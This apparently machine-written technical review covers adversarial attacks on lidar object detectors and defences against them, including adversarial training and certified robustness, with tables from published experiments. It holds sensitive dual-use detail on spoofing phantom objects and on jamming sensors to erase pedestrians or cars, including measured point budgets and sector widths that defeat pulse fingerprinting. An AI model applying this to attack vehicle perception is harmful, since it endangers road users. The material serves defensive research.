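# Adversarial training and certified robustness for lidar object detectors

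## What does a lidar detector take in, and what counts as a defense?

Lidar (short for light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light. Almost all makers of self-driving cars use it, and software in the car searches the measurements for other cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Researchers have shown that an outsider can tamper with these measurements, for instance by firing a laser at the sensor, and make the software report a car on an empty road or miss a real one. One defense, adversarial training, trains the software on tampered measurements together with the correct answers. Another, certified robustness, provides a mathematical proof that tampering within a stated limit cannot change a given output. Both were first developed for software that assigns a single label to an image, and how well they work for lidar depends a good deal on how the sensor and the software work.

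### From laser pulses to points

A lidar fires a short pulse of light in a known direction and times the reflection. A reflection that arrives after time t comes from a surface at distance ct/2, where c is the speed of light, so a delay of 200 nanoseconds means 30 metres. The review *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020) divides the instrument into a rangefinder, which does the timing, and a scanning system, which steers the beam through a series of horizontal and vertical angles. Direction and distance give a position in space. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) describes each point as that position plus the intensity of the reflection, and the points from one sweep as the point cloud. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated attacks, models the lidar used for Waymo's public driving dataset as 64 beams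 at about 2,651 horizontal steps, which gives roughly 170,000 rays per sweep, ten times a second.

Each ray normally yields one point. The receiver records the returning light as a waveform (brightness over time), and a signal processor picks out a peak, usually the strongest. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato et al., 2026) explains that the sensor discards the rest of the waveform to save storage, bandwidth and time. Because a beam has some width, it can strike two surfaces, one behind the other. *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (2026) notes that some units let the user choose the strongest or the last return, and that cars generally use the strongest. Rain, road spray, foliage and chain-link fences often send back several reflections of one pulse, according to *Coherent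 lidar for ride-hailing autonomous vehicles* (2025). Some sensors register up to two returns per beam, as Ouster's manual page *Return Order* describes.

If an attacker's false pulse is brighter than the true reflection, it usually replaces the real point on that ray with a false one. In the ATLAS simulation, a false point nearest the sensor hides everything behind it on its ray, except for a 1 percent chance that a second return survives.

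The rays leave the sensor at fixed angles, so the gaps between them widen with distance. Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, calculated how many beams of an 80-beam roadside lidar cross a car: 43 at 20 metres, 21 at 40 metres and 10 at 80 metres. The horizontal gaps widen in the same way, so doubling the distance leaves about a quarter of the points. Slender objects return fewer points, and a bicycle at 20 metres returns about as many as a car at 40. Cui and colleagues treated 40 points as the minimum an annotator needed to place a box reliably. A car returned at least that many out to about 20 metres with a 16-beam lidar and beyond 80 metres with a 128-beam one. When a parked vehicle partly hid the car, the 80-beam lidar lost a median of 80 percent of the car's points.

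To be useful on real streets, a detector has to recognise cars from a few dozen points, which also makes it vulnerable. An unobstructed car just ahead returns about 2,000 points, but Sun and colleagues got three detectors to report a car 5 to 8 metres ahead from only 60 false points, in about 80 percent of attempts. A cluster that sparse would be normal for a car half hidden behind another one, but the detectors didn't check whether anything was in front of it.

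### From points to boxes

A detector turns the point cloud into a list of 3D boxes, each with a position, a size, a heading, a class such as car or cyclist, and a confidence score. The points are unordered and leave most of the space empty, so the detector must first organize them. Detectors differ greatly in how they do this.

*VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) divides the space ahead of the car into voxels, boxes 20 centimetres long and wide and 40 centimetres high. The region it searches for cars holds about 1.4 million voxels, and typically more than 90 percent are empty. If a voxel holds more than 35 points, VoxelNet keeps a random 35. In each occupied voxel, a small network computes features from every point's coordinates, reflectance and offset from the average position of the voxel's points, then keeps the largest value of each feature across its points. Convolutional layers combine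 each voxel's features with those of its neighbours, and the last layers output scores and boxes for each place on a map of the scene. Voxel-based detectors have become the dominant kind for large driving scenes, according to *RayMamba* (2026).

*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) dropped the vertical divisions and sorted the points into columns, or pillars, 16 centimetres square. A sweep from a 64-beam lidar fills 6,000 to 9,000 pillars and leaves about 97 percent empty. The features of each pillar become one pixel of a bird's-eye image, which ordinary image convolutions then process. This design let PointPillars process 62 scans a second, compared with 4.4 for VoxelNet.

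*PointRCNN* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2018) computes features for the raw points without using a grid. It labels each point as foreground or background and proposes a box from each foreground point. A second stage gathers the points inside each of the 100 best proposals and corrects the box and its score.

All three networks produce many overlapping boxes for the same car, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It discards every box whose score falls below a threshold, outputs the box with the highest score, deletes the remaining boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats until none are left. The outputs therefore depend on one another, so an attacker who raises the score of one badly placed box can delete a well-placed one.

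### What an attacker changes

An attacker can move, remove or add points. In *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) built one attack of each kind and ran them against eight detectors. All three attacks start from gradients, which measure how much the detector's error would rise if each point shifted slightly.

- **Moving.** The attack shifts the points step by step in the most damaging direction, and no point may end up further from its origin than a set limit, between 0.5 and 10 centimetres.
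- **Removing.** The attack ranks the points by the size of their gradients and deletes the top ones over ten rounds, up to 2 percent of the scan.
- **Adding.** The attack copies points from the most sensitive places and shifts the copies by up to a metre. It adds 164 points on KITTI, a street dataset from a single 64-beam lidar, and 500 on Waymo's.

These are white-box attacks because the attacker needs access to the detector's inner workings to compute the gradients. A black-box attack doesn't need this access. The testing toolkit *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) still uses the same three white-box operations, along with one black-box attack. Spoofing a real sensor with a laser amounts to adding and removing points, and the number of points has grown from a couple of hundred to thousands. Moving a point is equivalent to removing one and adding another, so a proof that covers adding and removing points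 also covers movement, with each moved point counting as two changes.

The budgets for moving, removing and adding points come in different units, so any ranking of which does the most harm partly reflects the sizes the experimenters chose. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, attacked two recent detectors and two older ones. CenterPoint, one of the older pair, lost 65.5 percent of its accuracy on cars in the nuScenes dataset when points were moved, 15.1 percent when they were removed and 3.9 percent when they were added. Across all their tests, the recent detectors were as vulnerable as the older ones, despite being more accurate on ordinary scans.

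An attack can make the detector draw a box where nothing stands, called a phantom object, or leave a real object without a box. A phantom can make a car brake hard on an open road, and a missed object is one the car may drive into. Attackers add points mostly to create phantoms and remove points mostly to hide real objects, while moving points can do both in the same scan.

### Counting the damage

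Whether a box counts as correct depends on its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box:

IoU = volume shared by the two boxes / volume covered by the two together

For example, a car might fill a box 4 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, or 12 cubic metres, and a detector might output a box of the same size half a metre too far forward. The two boxes share 3.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 10.5 cubic metres and together cover 12 + 12 − 10.5 = 13.5, so the IoU is 0.78. KITTI requires an IoU above 0.7 for a car, so the box counts as a correct detection. If the box is a full metre too far forward, the IoU drops to 9/15 = 0.6, and the car counts as missed and the box as a false detection.

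Suppose the street has two such cars and the detector outputs three boxes: a correct one with confidence 0.9, a phantom with 0.7 and a correct one with 0.5. To compute average precision, we go through the boxes from highest to lowest confidence, note at each correct box what share of the boxes so far are correct, and average these shares over the real cars. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so average precision is 0.83. (Benchmarks differ slightly in how they compute this.) If the phantom had confidence 0.4, below both correct boxes, average precision would be 1. Mean average precision, mAP, is the average precision averaged over the classes.

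mAP can stay high even when an attack succeeds. In the hardest ATLAS test with a phantom car at a fixed spot on the road, the detector MSF-8f had an mAP of 74.1, compared with 74.4 on clean scans, even though it reported the phantom in 54 percent of attempts. One false car per scan barely lowers mAP because the dataset contains so many real objects.

Attack success rate measures the attempts directly, but papers define it differently, so their rates are comparable only if the definitions match. Zhang, Panse and colleagues count a phantom as a success if some box overlaps the planted car with an IoU of at least 0.7, and a removal as a success if no box overlaps the real car that well. This probably undercounts dangerous phantoms, since a badly placed false box would also make a car brake, and overcounts dangerous misses, since a box one metre off still gives warning of the car. Chandorkar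 and colleagues leave out objects the detector already missed before the attack. Suppose an attacker tries to hide 100 cars and the detector misses 50, including 20 it had already missed on the clean scans. Counting every miss gives a success rate of 50 percent, while their method gives 30 out of 80, or 37.5 percent. They also count a correct box as a success for the attacker if its confidence falls below 0.15.

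### Tested defenses and proven ones

The designers of an empirical defense test it by attacking the defended detector and reporting how often it fails, so their result holds only for the attacks they ran. A certified defense comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated budget, whatever method the attacker uses. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first certified defense for image detectors and contrasts it with adversarial training, which may work well in tests and still fail against a stronger attacker.

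An experiment by Zhang, Hou and Yuan shows how misleading a test can be. They let every point move by up to 10 centimetres and attacked SECOND, a voxel detector, with a standard method. SECOND kept 94 percent of its clean mAP, more likely because the attack was flawed than because the detector was robust. The attack computed its directions for points in their old voxels, but the shifted points landed in new ones. When the experimenters reversed the direction of every shift, SECOND kept only 71 percent.

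For this reason, the test that counts is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defense. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) reports that such attacks succeeded 100 percent of the time against existing defenses for classifiers of single objects. Zhang, Hou and Yuan found that flipping or otherwise transforming the scan before detection also does little to protect detectors once the attacker knows which transformation to expect.

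A certificate holds against any attack within its budget, including new ones. One that covers 10 added points guarantees nothing against an attacker who adds 200. A certificate also doesn't show that an answer is correct, because a wrong box can be provably stable too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a system answers both correctly and with a certificate.

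### Why a street is harder than a single object

A classifier takes a point cloud containing one object and returns one label. Certifying it means proving that this label stays the same under any allowed perturbation of the input. Most point cloud certificates are for such classifiers.

A detector outputs a list of boxes that varies in length and has no particular order, and Chiang and colleagues show why this makes robustness harder to prove. Their method compares the outputs for many randomly altered copies of the input. If one copy produces an extra box near the top of the list, every later box moves down a place, and the method compares one car's box with another's. They had to sort the boxes and divide them into groups before the proof gave useful results. Proving that no phantom can appear requires even more, because the proof must cover every place where there is now no box. Shi and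 colleagues point out that some detectors consider 80,000 to 100,000 candidate boxes per scene.

Boxes are also continuous, and one can shift by a few centimetres without harm, whereas a label either changes or doesn't. A useful certificate has to bound how far each coordinate can shift and then show that even the worst box within those bounds overlaps the true one well enough. An image box has four coordinates, while a lidar box has seven: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its heading. Chiang and colleagues add that detectors are harder to certify in practice because their multi-stage pipelines are difficult to analyse and they take far more computation to train than classifiers.

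The last difficulty is that a perturbation budget that is small relative to the scan can match or exceed the number of points on the object under attack. The classifiers that Zhou and Tuzel set out to scale up worked on about 1,000 points, all of them on the object, while a lidar scan has about 100,000. Adding 200 points changes a fifth of the classifier's input and only 0.2 percent of the scan, but 200 points are five times what a distant car may return. A budget of 2 percent of a 100,000-point scan is 2,000 points, as many as a whole car returns at close range. An attacker who can remove every point on a car leaves only a gap, and present detectors make almost no use of such gaps. When the ATLAS simulation deleted every point in a 20-degree sector around a vehicle, all nine detectors missed the vehicle in at least 94 percent of attempts.

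## How many points can a real attacker add or remove?

Researchers have added and removed points on real sensors. On the most-tested lidar, the largest reported number of false points rose from about 100 per sweep in 2019 to more than 16,000 in 2024. Most of the largest counts include points wherever they landed, but an attacker who wants to create a phantom car has to put them in the right places. Removing points takes less precision. In road tests at up to 60 km/h, a device beside the road erased nearly every point on a pedestrian.

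### Adding points

Most of the counts come from one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating lidar with 16 beams. An early attack added only 10 points to its scans, in a single horizontal line. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) added about 100 points indoors, across all 16 beams and 8 degrees horizontally, and about 60 appeared reliably. When they pasted the recorded points into road scans at 100 angles around the car, the detector in Baidu's Apollo driving software never reported an obstacle. After they optimized the arrangement of the points against that detector, it reported one in about 75 percent of attempts.

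A year later, Sun and colleagues spoofed 200 stable points within 10 degrees on the same lidar model that Cao and colleagues had used. Both groups measured their point counts physically, but they tested detectors by inserting points into recorded scans, which assumes that an attacker could arrange the points into car-like shapes.

In 2023 *PLA-LiDAR* raised the maximum to 4,200 points, with attacks from up to 15 metres away. According to Zhang and colleagues, its phantoms fooled PointPillars and SECOND in 51 to 98 percent of cases. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues attacked a VLP-16 at distances of 2 to 10 metres. They added 6,131 to 6,575 points indoors and 6,514 to 7,950 outdoors, where there are fewer real reflections to interfere with the false ones. The points filled a sector of 82 to 102 degrees. They also drew a car, a person and lettering,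 and measured how accurately each point landed, whereas earlier work on phantoms had assumed that accuracy.

In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used electromagnetic interference instead of a laser to produce more than 16,500 false points in one sweep of a VLP-16, forming a circular wall around the sensor. In a separate test, they used the same method to create a false pedestrian, but they don't report how many points it contained, so the 16,500 figure doesn't show how many points an attacker can arrange into an object.

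They say their attack added five times as many points as the strongest laser attack at the same rotation speed, which they take to have added 3,000. Rotation speed matters because a lidar that turns more slowly fires more pulses per turn. A VLP-16 fires 16 pulses every 55.3 microseconds, so at ten turns a second it produces about 28,900 rays per sweep, of which about 6,650 fall in a sector of 82.7 degrees. Sato and colleagues filled 98.5 percent of such a sector with 6,523 points, so their lidar was almost certainly making about ten turns a second. If the lidar in the interference test was turning at the same speed, that attack added about two and a half times as many points as Sato and colleagues did, and 57 percent of the rays in the sweep carried a false point.

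### What limits the shape

The beam angles are fixed, so an attacker can only choose a distance along each ray. The VLP-16's beams are 2 degrees apart vertically, or 35 centimetres at a range of 10 metres, so a phantom pedestrian at that range consists of about five rows of points. Each false point replaces a real one, so a phantom in front of a wall also removes some of the wall's points.

A sparse phantom object leaves some of the rays within its outline unaltered, so the scan still contains real points from behind it. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) based the defense in *Shadow-Catcher* on these points and considered it effective within 10 metres against an attacker who could add 200 points. They acknowledged that no such defense would work once an attacker could match the lidar's density. Sato and colleagues came close to that density on the VLP-16, spoofing 87 to 99 percent of the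 rays in the sector they attacked.

Timing errors blur the injected shape. Sato and colleagues measured an error in the position of points of about 10 centimetres within a sweep and about 35 centimetres between one sweep and the next, equivalent to timing errors of 0.7 and 2.3 nanoseconds. A box 4 metres long that slides forward by 35 centimetres still overlaps its old position with an IoU of 0.84, so the larger error may confuse software that tracks objects from sweep to sweep more than a detector that looks at one sweep.

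Newer lidars limit attackers more strictly, largely because of features meant to keep nearby lidars from interfering with each other. Some vary when they send each pulse (timing randomization), so an attacker can't predict when a false reflection should arrive. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists nine models, and five of the six newer ones do this, while none of the three older ones do. The sixth newer model, Hesai's XT32, uses pulse fingerprinting, which sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap and accepts only reflections with the matching gap.

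Sato and colleagues tried to add as many false points as possible on each of seven sensors. They added 19,182 on the Livox Horizon, 9,711 on the Velodyne VLP-32c, 6,523 on the VLP-16, 3,203 on the RoboSense Helios, 321 on the Intel L515, 113 on the XT32 and 28 on the Ouster OS1-32. The attacker could form a shape chosen in advance only on the VLP-16. The VLP-32c fires two beams at once, so its false points came in pairs at equal distances. On the other five sensors, the attacker could not control the distances. The Horizon's 19,182 points outnumber those that interference produced on the VLP-16, but they resemble noise more than an object.

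The vehicle's motion also reduces the number of spoofed points. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues projected a phantom wall in front of a vehicle driving at 60 km/h with a VLP-32c on its roof. The wall averaged 248 points when it was 50 to 60 metres ahead, 1,016 at 20 to 30 metres and 410 in the last 10 metres, and it never spanned much more than 10 degrees. That is about a tenth of what the earlier experiment achieved on the same sensor model when it was stationary. Even so, in a slower test at 15 km/h, a vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware stopped in front of such a wall and stayed there as long as the attack lasted.

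*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extends the attacks by coordinating false points across successive sweeps, in urban areas and indoor spaces, to mislead the software that estimates a vehicle's own position.

### Removing points

To hide an object, an attacker can make its points vanish or scatter them to random distances so that no outline remains. An attack on older lidars removed about 4,000 points, but the attacker had to predict when the sensor would fire. In 2023 experiments, Sato and colleagues avoided this by jamming the sensor, which means flooding it with pulses. Jamming removed more than 5,000 points from an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars, and timing randomization didn't prevent it. Fingerprinting worked better. On the XT32 and another Hesai lidar with this feature, the AT128, jamming erased at most about 20 percent of the points.

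The 2025 study got past fingerprinting by concentrating the attack on one sector of the sweep. Indoors, with the attacking laser 2 metres from the sensor, the share of points erased depended on the width of that sector:

| Sensor | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT128 | 97% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| XT32 | 97% | 96% | 78% | 58% | 47% | 38% |

The AT128 figures are better known, partly because the ATLAS simulation uses only that row. On the XT32, the attack fades quickly beyond 20 degrees, but a narrow sector is usually enough. Sato and colleagues found that at least 95 percent of the objects more than 6 metres away in KITTI fit into a sector 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. Outdoors, they used the attack to hide a real car 12 metres from an XT32, and PointPillars missed it in 98 percent of scans over 15 seconds.

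They then drove a car past a pedestrian at 10 to 60 km/h while a device 10 metres from the pedestrian attacked the lidar on the car's roof. With a Livox Horizon, which has no fingerprinting, the detector missed the pedestrian in 96 to 100 percent of scans at distances of 20 to 70 metres. The success rate fell to between 76 and 97 percent at 10 to 20 metres, and to between 59 and 93 percent within 10 metres. Driving faster did not make the attack less successful. At 60 km/h a car needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting the driver's reaction time, so the attack hid the pedestrian in nearly every scan until the car was too close to stop.

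The attack erased 93 to 100 percent of the pedestrian's points beyond 20 metres and 75 to 97 percent within 20. Sato and colleagues concluded that an attacker must erase about 95 percent to fool the detector completely. By that standard, erasing 78 percent of the XT32's points in a 30-degree sector would often leave an object visible.

The results from the same drive with an AT128 are harder to interpret. At 60 km/h the attack's success rate was 100 percent beyond 40 metres, 87 percent at 30 to 40 metres and 50 percent at 20 to 30 metres. But even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian in only 32 to 53 percent of scans within 40 metres. At 20 to 30 metres the figure was 49 percent, so a 50 percent success rate there is no evidence that the attack hid the pedestrian. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success rate at closer range to sweeps in which their device failed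 to pick up the lidar's signal and so didn't fire.

In a final test, the Autoware vehicle drove into an inflatable car at 5 km/h because jamming had removed most of the car's points from the scan. The software found objects by grouping nearby points rather than with a trained network. A better-trained detector could not have helped much, because so little of the car remained.

Interference removes points without careful aiming, but only at short range. Jin and colleagues erased a VLP-16's entire scan when the source was within 1.5 metres of the sensor. They could still hide a car from 5.5 metres if the source was nearly in line with the car. The attack succeeded in 436 of 500 scans from a car following a slowly moving vehicle, and in 167 of 200 from the roadside within 4 metres. A weaker form of the attack only shifts points, randomly forward or back along their rays by up to about 10 centimetres.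 In simulation, five detectors kept more than 92 percent of their average precision under these shifts.

Points lost to jamming can sometimes be recovered. Yoshida and colleagues used the waveform data that a lidar normally discards to reconstruct 92 percent of hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73 percent in driving tests.

### Measured against objects and whole scans

Hau and colleagues counted the points from a 64-beam lidar inside the labelled boxes of the KITTI dataset. Their averages include partly hidden objects, and their table has no entry for 30 to 35 metres.

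| Distance | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 4,858 | 1,187 | 1,718 |
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | 455 | 651 |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 207 | 263 |
| 15–20 m | 405 | 99 | 125 |
| 20–25 m | 208 | 62 | 78 |
| 25–30 m | 117 | 42 | 53 |
| 35–40 m | 73 | 27 | 37 |
| 40–45 m | 51 | 29 | 17 |
| 45–50 m | 36 | 16 | 12 |

The 60 points added in 2019 match what a pedestrian returns at 20 to 25 metres, and the 200 points added in 2020 match a car at that distance or a pedestrian at 10 to 15 metres. The phantom wall in the moving-vehicle test had, at its densest, more points than an average car returns at 10 to 15 metres. An attacker who can add 4,200 points has twice as many as a car returns at 5 to 10 metres, and no longer needs to exploit a detector's willingness to accept cars with few points.

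These comparisons mix sensors, because the attackers' point counts come mostly from 16-beam lidars. According to Sato and colleagues, the 2,000 points of a car just ahead span 15 degrees, but a VLP-16 turning ten times a second fires only about 1,200 rays across that angle, and some of them pass over the car. A phantom therefore needs fewer points on that sensor than the table suggests. None of these experiments produced a chosen shape on a 64-beam lidar. Cao and colleagues expected their laser's limited pulse rate to prevent an attacker from reaching more vertical angles on a 64-beam lidar than on a 16-beam one.

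When a VLP-16 spins ten times a second, 60 points are 0.2 percent of a sweep, 200 are 0.7 percent, 4,200 are 15 percent and 7,950 are 27 percent. A Waymo sweep has 170,000 rays, so 4,200 points would be only 2.5 percent of it.

Removal scales differently, because an attack that covers a sector affects every ray in it. A 20-degree sector is 5.6 percent of the circle on any rotating lidar, or up to 1,600 rays on the VLP-16 and up to 9,400 on Waymo's lidar. A denser sensor therefore makes a phantom harder to create but gives little protection against removal, and it increases the number of changed points that a certificate would have to cover.

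| Experiment | Sensor and conditions | Measured budget | Control over shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adding** | | | |
| Cao and colleagues, 2019 | VLP-16, indoors | About 100 points, 60 of them reliable | Adjustable within 8°; no object drawn |
| Sun and colleagues, 2020 | VLP-16 | 200 points | Adjustable within 10°; no object drawn |
| *PLA-LiDAR*, 2023 | Laser, up to 15 m away | 4,200 points | Phantoms modelled on recorded objects |
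| Sato and colleagues, 2023 | VLP-16, 2–10 m away | 6,131–7,950 points | Car, person and lettering, with errors of 10–35 cm |
| Sato and colleagues, 2023 | Five newer lidars | 28–19,182 points | None |
| Jin and colleagues, 2024 | VLP-16, interference | Over 16,500 points | Circular wall; pedestrian drawn separately, no count |
| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | VLP-32c at 60 km/h | 248–1,016 points on average | Flat wall |
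| **Removing** | | | |
| Jin and colleagues, 2024 | VLP-16, interference | Whole scan within 1.5 m; one car from up to 5.5 m | Not applicable |
| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | AT128, indoors | 90–100% of points in sectors of 10–60° | Sector only |
| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | XT32, indoors | 97% of points at 10°, falling to 38% at 60° | Sector only |
| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | Horizon at 10–60 km/h | 93–100% of a pedestrian's points at 20–70 m | Sector only |

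## How does adversarial training work on a point cloud, and what does it gain?

A spoofer changes hundreds or thousands of points before the detector runs. Adversarial training leaves the sensor unchanged and aims to make the detector cope with those changes. For whole street scenes, most of the evidence comes from the study by Zhang, Hou and Yuan. In four of their eight detectors, training raised the average mAP when points were moved from 16 to 45 and lowered mAP on clean scans by about one point. The gains against removed points were smaller, and training on added points made two detectors much worse. Some of the remaining results look implausible because the detectors scored higher under attack than on clean scans.

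### One training step

Training adjusts a detector's weights, the numbers inside the network, so as to lower its loss. The loss is a single number that grows when the detector gives an object the wrong class or puts a box in the wrong place. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the training scans. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ: the average over all training scans of [ the maximum over P′ in B(P) of L(P′, G; θ) ]

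In the min-max objective, θ stands for the weights, P for a clean scan, G for its true boxes, L for the loss, and B(P) for every scan an attacker could make from P within the attack budget. For attacks that move points, *LiDAR-SHIELD* defines the attacker's half as choosing the shifts of all points that maximize the loss, with no shift longer than a limit ε.

A scan of 100,000 points has 300,000 coordinates, so finding the exact maximum is out of the question. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from small random shifts and then repeatedly moves the points a short way in the direction that raises the loss. With PGD as the attack, one training step goes like this:

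1. Run the scan through the detector and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each point's three coordinates.
3. Move each point a fixed distance along its gradient. A gradient of (3, 0, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), so a step of 1 centimetre moves the point 0.6 centimetres forward and 0.8 up. Pull any point that has strayed further than ε back to the limit.
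4. Repeat the first three steps if the attack has more than one iteration.
5. Run the changed scan through the detector, compute the loss against the same true boxes, and adjust the weights to lower it.

To train on removed or added points, step 3 deletes or copies the most sensitive points instead.

Each training step computes the attack against the detector's current weights, so the attack changes as the detector does. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, worked out this procedure for a large image classifier. They attacked half of the images in each batch of 32. They drew the limit on the perturbation's size at random for each image, because a network trained at one fixed limit became robust only at that limit.

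Each iteration of the attack requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. A one-iteration attack therefore roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and a 40-iteration attack multiplies it by about 41. The finished detector runs as fast as before. To save time, Zhang, Hou and Yuan trained on one-iteration attacks and tested the detectors with 40 iterations.

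One-step adversarial training has a poor record on images. Kurakin and colleagues used it to train a classifier that labelled 73.9 percent of images correctly under a one-step attack at their largest perturbation limit, but only 1.5 percent under an iterative attack at the same limit. They also tried training on iterative attacks, which did not help.

The training attacks on the lidar detectors may have been weak. Zhang, Hou and Yuan give a step length of ε/30 for their iterative attacks. If they also used it for training, where ε was 5 centimetres, the gradient moved each point by less than 2 millimetres and the random start accounted for the rest of the movement. That would be close to training on random noise.

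### Why gradients mislead in a voxel detector

Most voxel detectors begin by averaging the points in each voxel. If a voxel holds five points, moving any one of them by 1 centimetre moves the average by 0.2 centimetres. All five points therefore have the same gradient, so the attack moves them together and can't change the shape of the cluster.

Moved points can also land in new voxels, which in SECOND are only 5 centimetres long and wide and 10 centimetres high. This can empty one voxel and fill another, which matters because SECOND's convolutions depend on which voxels are occupied. When Zhang, Hou and Yuan kept every moved point assigned to its old voxel, SECOND retained more than 98 percent of its clean mAP. When they reassigned the points, as would happen in reality, a 7-centimetre attack raised its mAP to 103 percent of the clean value.

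Zhang, Hou and Yuan therefore used reversed shifts in their later attacks on the voxel detectors. But the reversal works only with small voxels. With shifts limited to 10 centimetres, the reversed attack left SECOND with 71 percent of its clean mAP with 5-centimetre voxels, 74 percent with 10-centimetre voxels, 97 percent at 16 centimetres and 102 percent at 20. With the widest voxels, ordinary shifts did more damage, leaving 90 percent.

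An attacker can avoid the problem by computing the shifts on a different network. PointRCNN works on raw points, so each point has its own gradient and no boundaries to cross. Zhang, Hou and Yuan also computed shifts on a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every point instead of drawing boxes. The table shows the share of clean mAP that each detector kept when points moved by up to 10 centimetres.

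| Detector | Shifts computed on the detector itself | On PointRCNN | On a segmentation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 70.8% | 49.8% | 48.1% |
| Voxel-RCNN | 80.2% | 58.5% | 60.0% |
| PDV | 61.6% | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| Part-A² | 75.1% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| PV-RCNN | 49.8% | 50.7% | 43.2% |
| PointPillars | 7.3% | 81.3% | 80.2% |
| 3DSSD | 19.1% | 55.5% | 62.2% |
| PointRCNN | 14.4% | – | 56.9% |

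An attacker who knows the detector normally does the most harm, and this held for PointPillars, 3DSSD and PointRCNN. For SECOND, Voxel-RCNN and Part-A², the borrowed shifts did much more harm than the direct ones. A detector's robustness is limited by its worst result, so SECOND's figure is at most 48 percent, not 71. The voxel detectors are still more robust than the point-based ones, but by less than the direct attacks suggest.

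### Balancing clean and attacked scans

A detector trained on attacked scans can get worse on clean ones. The simplest remedy is to compute the loss on both versions of each scan and add the two, but then the larger loss can dominate. Zhang, Hou and Yuan proposed balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), which sets the weights of the two losses afresh at each step. It first turns the losses into two shares that sum to 1, with the larger share going to the version the detector handles better:

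p_clean = e^(−L_clean) / (e^(−L_clean) + e^(−L_adv)), and p_adv = 1 − p_clean

It then computes a raw weight for each version, which is large when the share is small:

v = −(1 − p)^γ × ln(p) + ζ

They set γ to 2, which concentrates the weight on the harder version, and ζ to 0.5, which keeps the easier one from dropping out. Finally, BAFT scales the two raw weights to sum to 1 and combines the losses:

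L_total = w_clean × L_clean + w_adv × L_adv

Suppose the loss is 1 on the clean scan and 2 on the attacked scan. The shares are then 0.73 and 0.27, the raw weights 0.52 and 1.20, and the final weights 0.30 and 0.70. If the loss on the attacked scan rises to 5, its final weight rises to 0.90. If the two losses are equal, each gets half the weight, as when the losses are simply added.

### What eight detectors gained

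Zhang, Hou and Yuan trained and tested on KITTI, with 3,712 scans for training and 3,769 for validation. They trained a separate version of each detector for each kind of attack and tested it against the same kind. In the tests, points moved by up to 10 centimetres, twice the limit used in training. Each cell gives mAP on clean scans, then mAP on attacked scans.

| Detector | Type | Normal training | Ordinary adversarial training | BAFT |
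|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | Voxel | 69.6 / 49.3 | 65.6 / 85.0 | 70.4 / 77.3 |
| Voxel-RCNN | Voxel | 74.4 / 59.7 | 73.2 / 69.7 | 76.6 / 78.4 |
| PDV | Voxel | 75.9 / 46.8 | 71.7 / 87.6 | 74.3 / 76.6 |
| Part-A² | Voxel | 74.9 / 56.2 | 72.7 / 83.3 | 74.1 / 82.1 |
| PointPillars | Pillar | 67.2 / 4.9 | 64.7 / 47.2 | 65.2 / 44.9 |
| PV-RCNN | Points and voxels | 71.0 / 35.4 | 73.3 / 60.5 | 75.2 / 67.5 |
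| 3DSSD | Point | 71.5 / 13.6 | 69.9 / 34.7 | 71.3 / 31.8 |
| PointRCNN | Point | 72.6 / 10.5 | 70.9 / 38.4 | 72.3 / 35.2 |

The lower four rows are the most believable. Ordinary adversarial training raised their average attacked mAP from 16.1 to 45.2 and lowered their clean average from 70.6 to 69.7. BAFT did about as well under attack, at 44.9, and averaged 71.0 on clean scans. The gain is large, but an attacker who moves points by 10 centimetres still cuts the accuracy of 3DSSD and PointRCNN by about half.

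The next table covers attacks that remove or add points, again with clean mAP first. The removal attack deleted 2 percent of the points in each scan, and the other added 164 points.

| Detector | Removing: normal | Removing: ordinary | Removing: BAFT | Adding: normal | Adding: ordinary | Adding: BAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.6 / 47.3 | 69.3 / 56.8 | 70.3 / 51.3 | 69.6 / 60.4 | 69.3 / 66.7 | 69.9 / 64.6 |
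| Voxel-RCNN | 74.4 / 48.2 | 75.8 / 52.3 | 76.7 / 51.8 | 74.4 / 66.8 | 74.5 / 75.2 | 75.3 / 73.1 |
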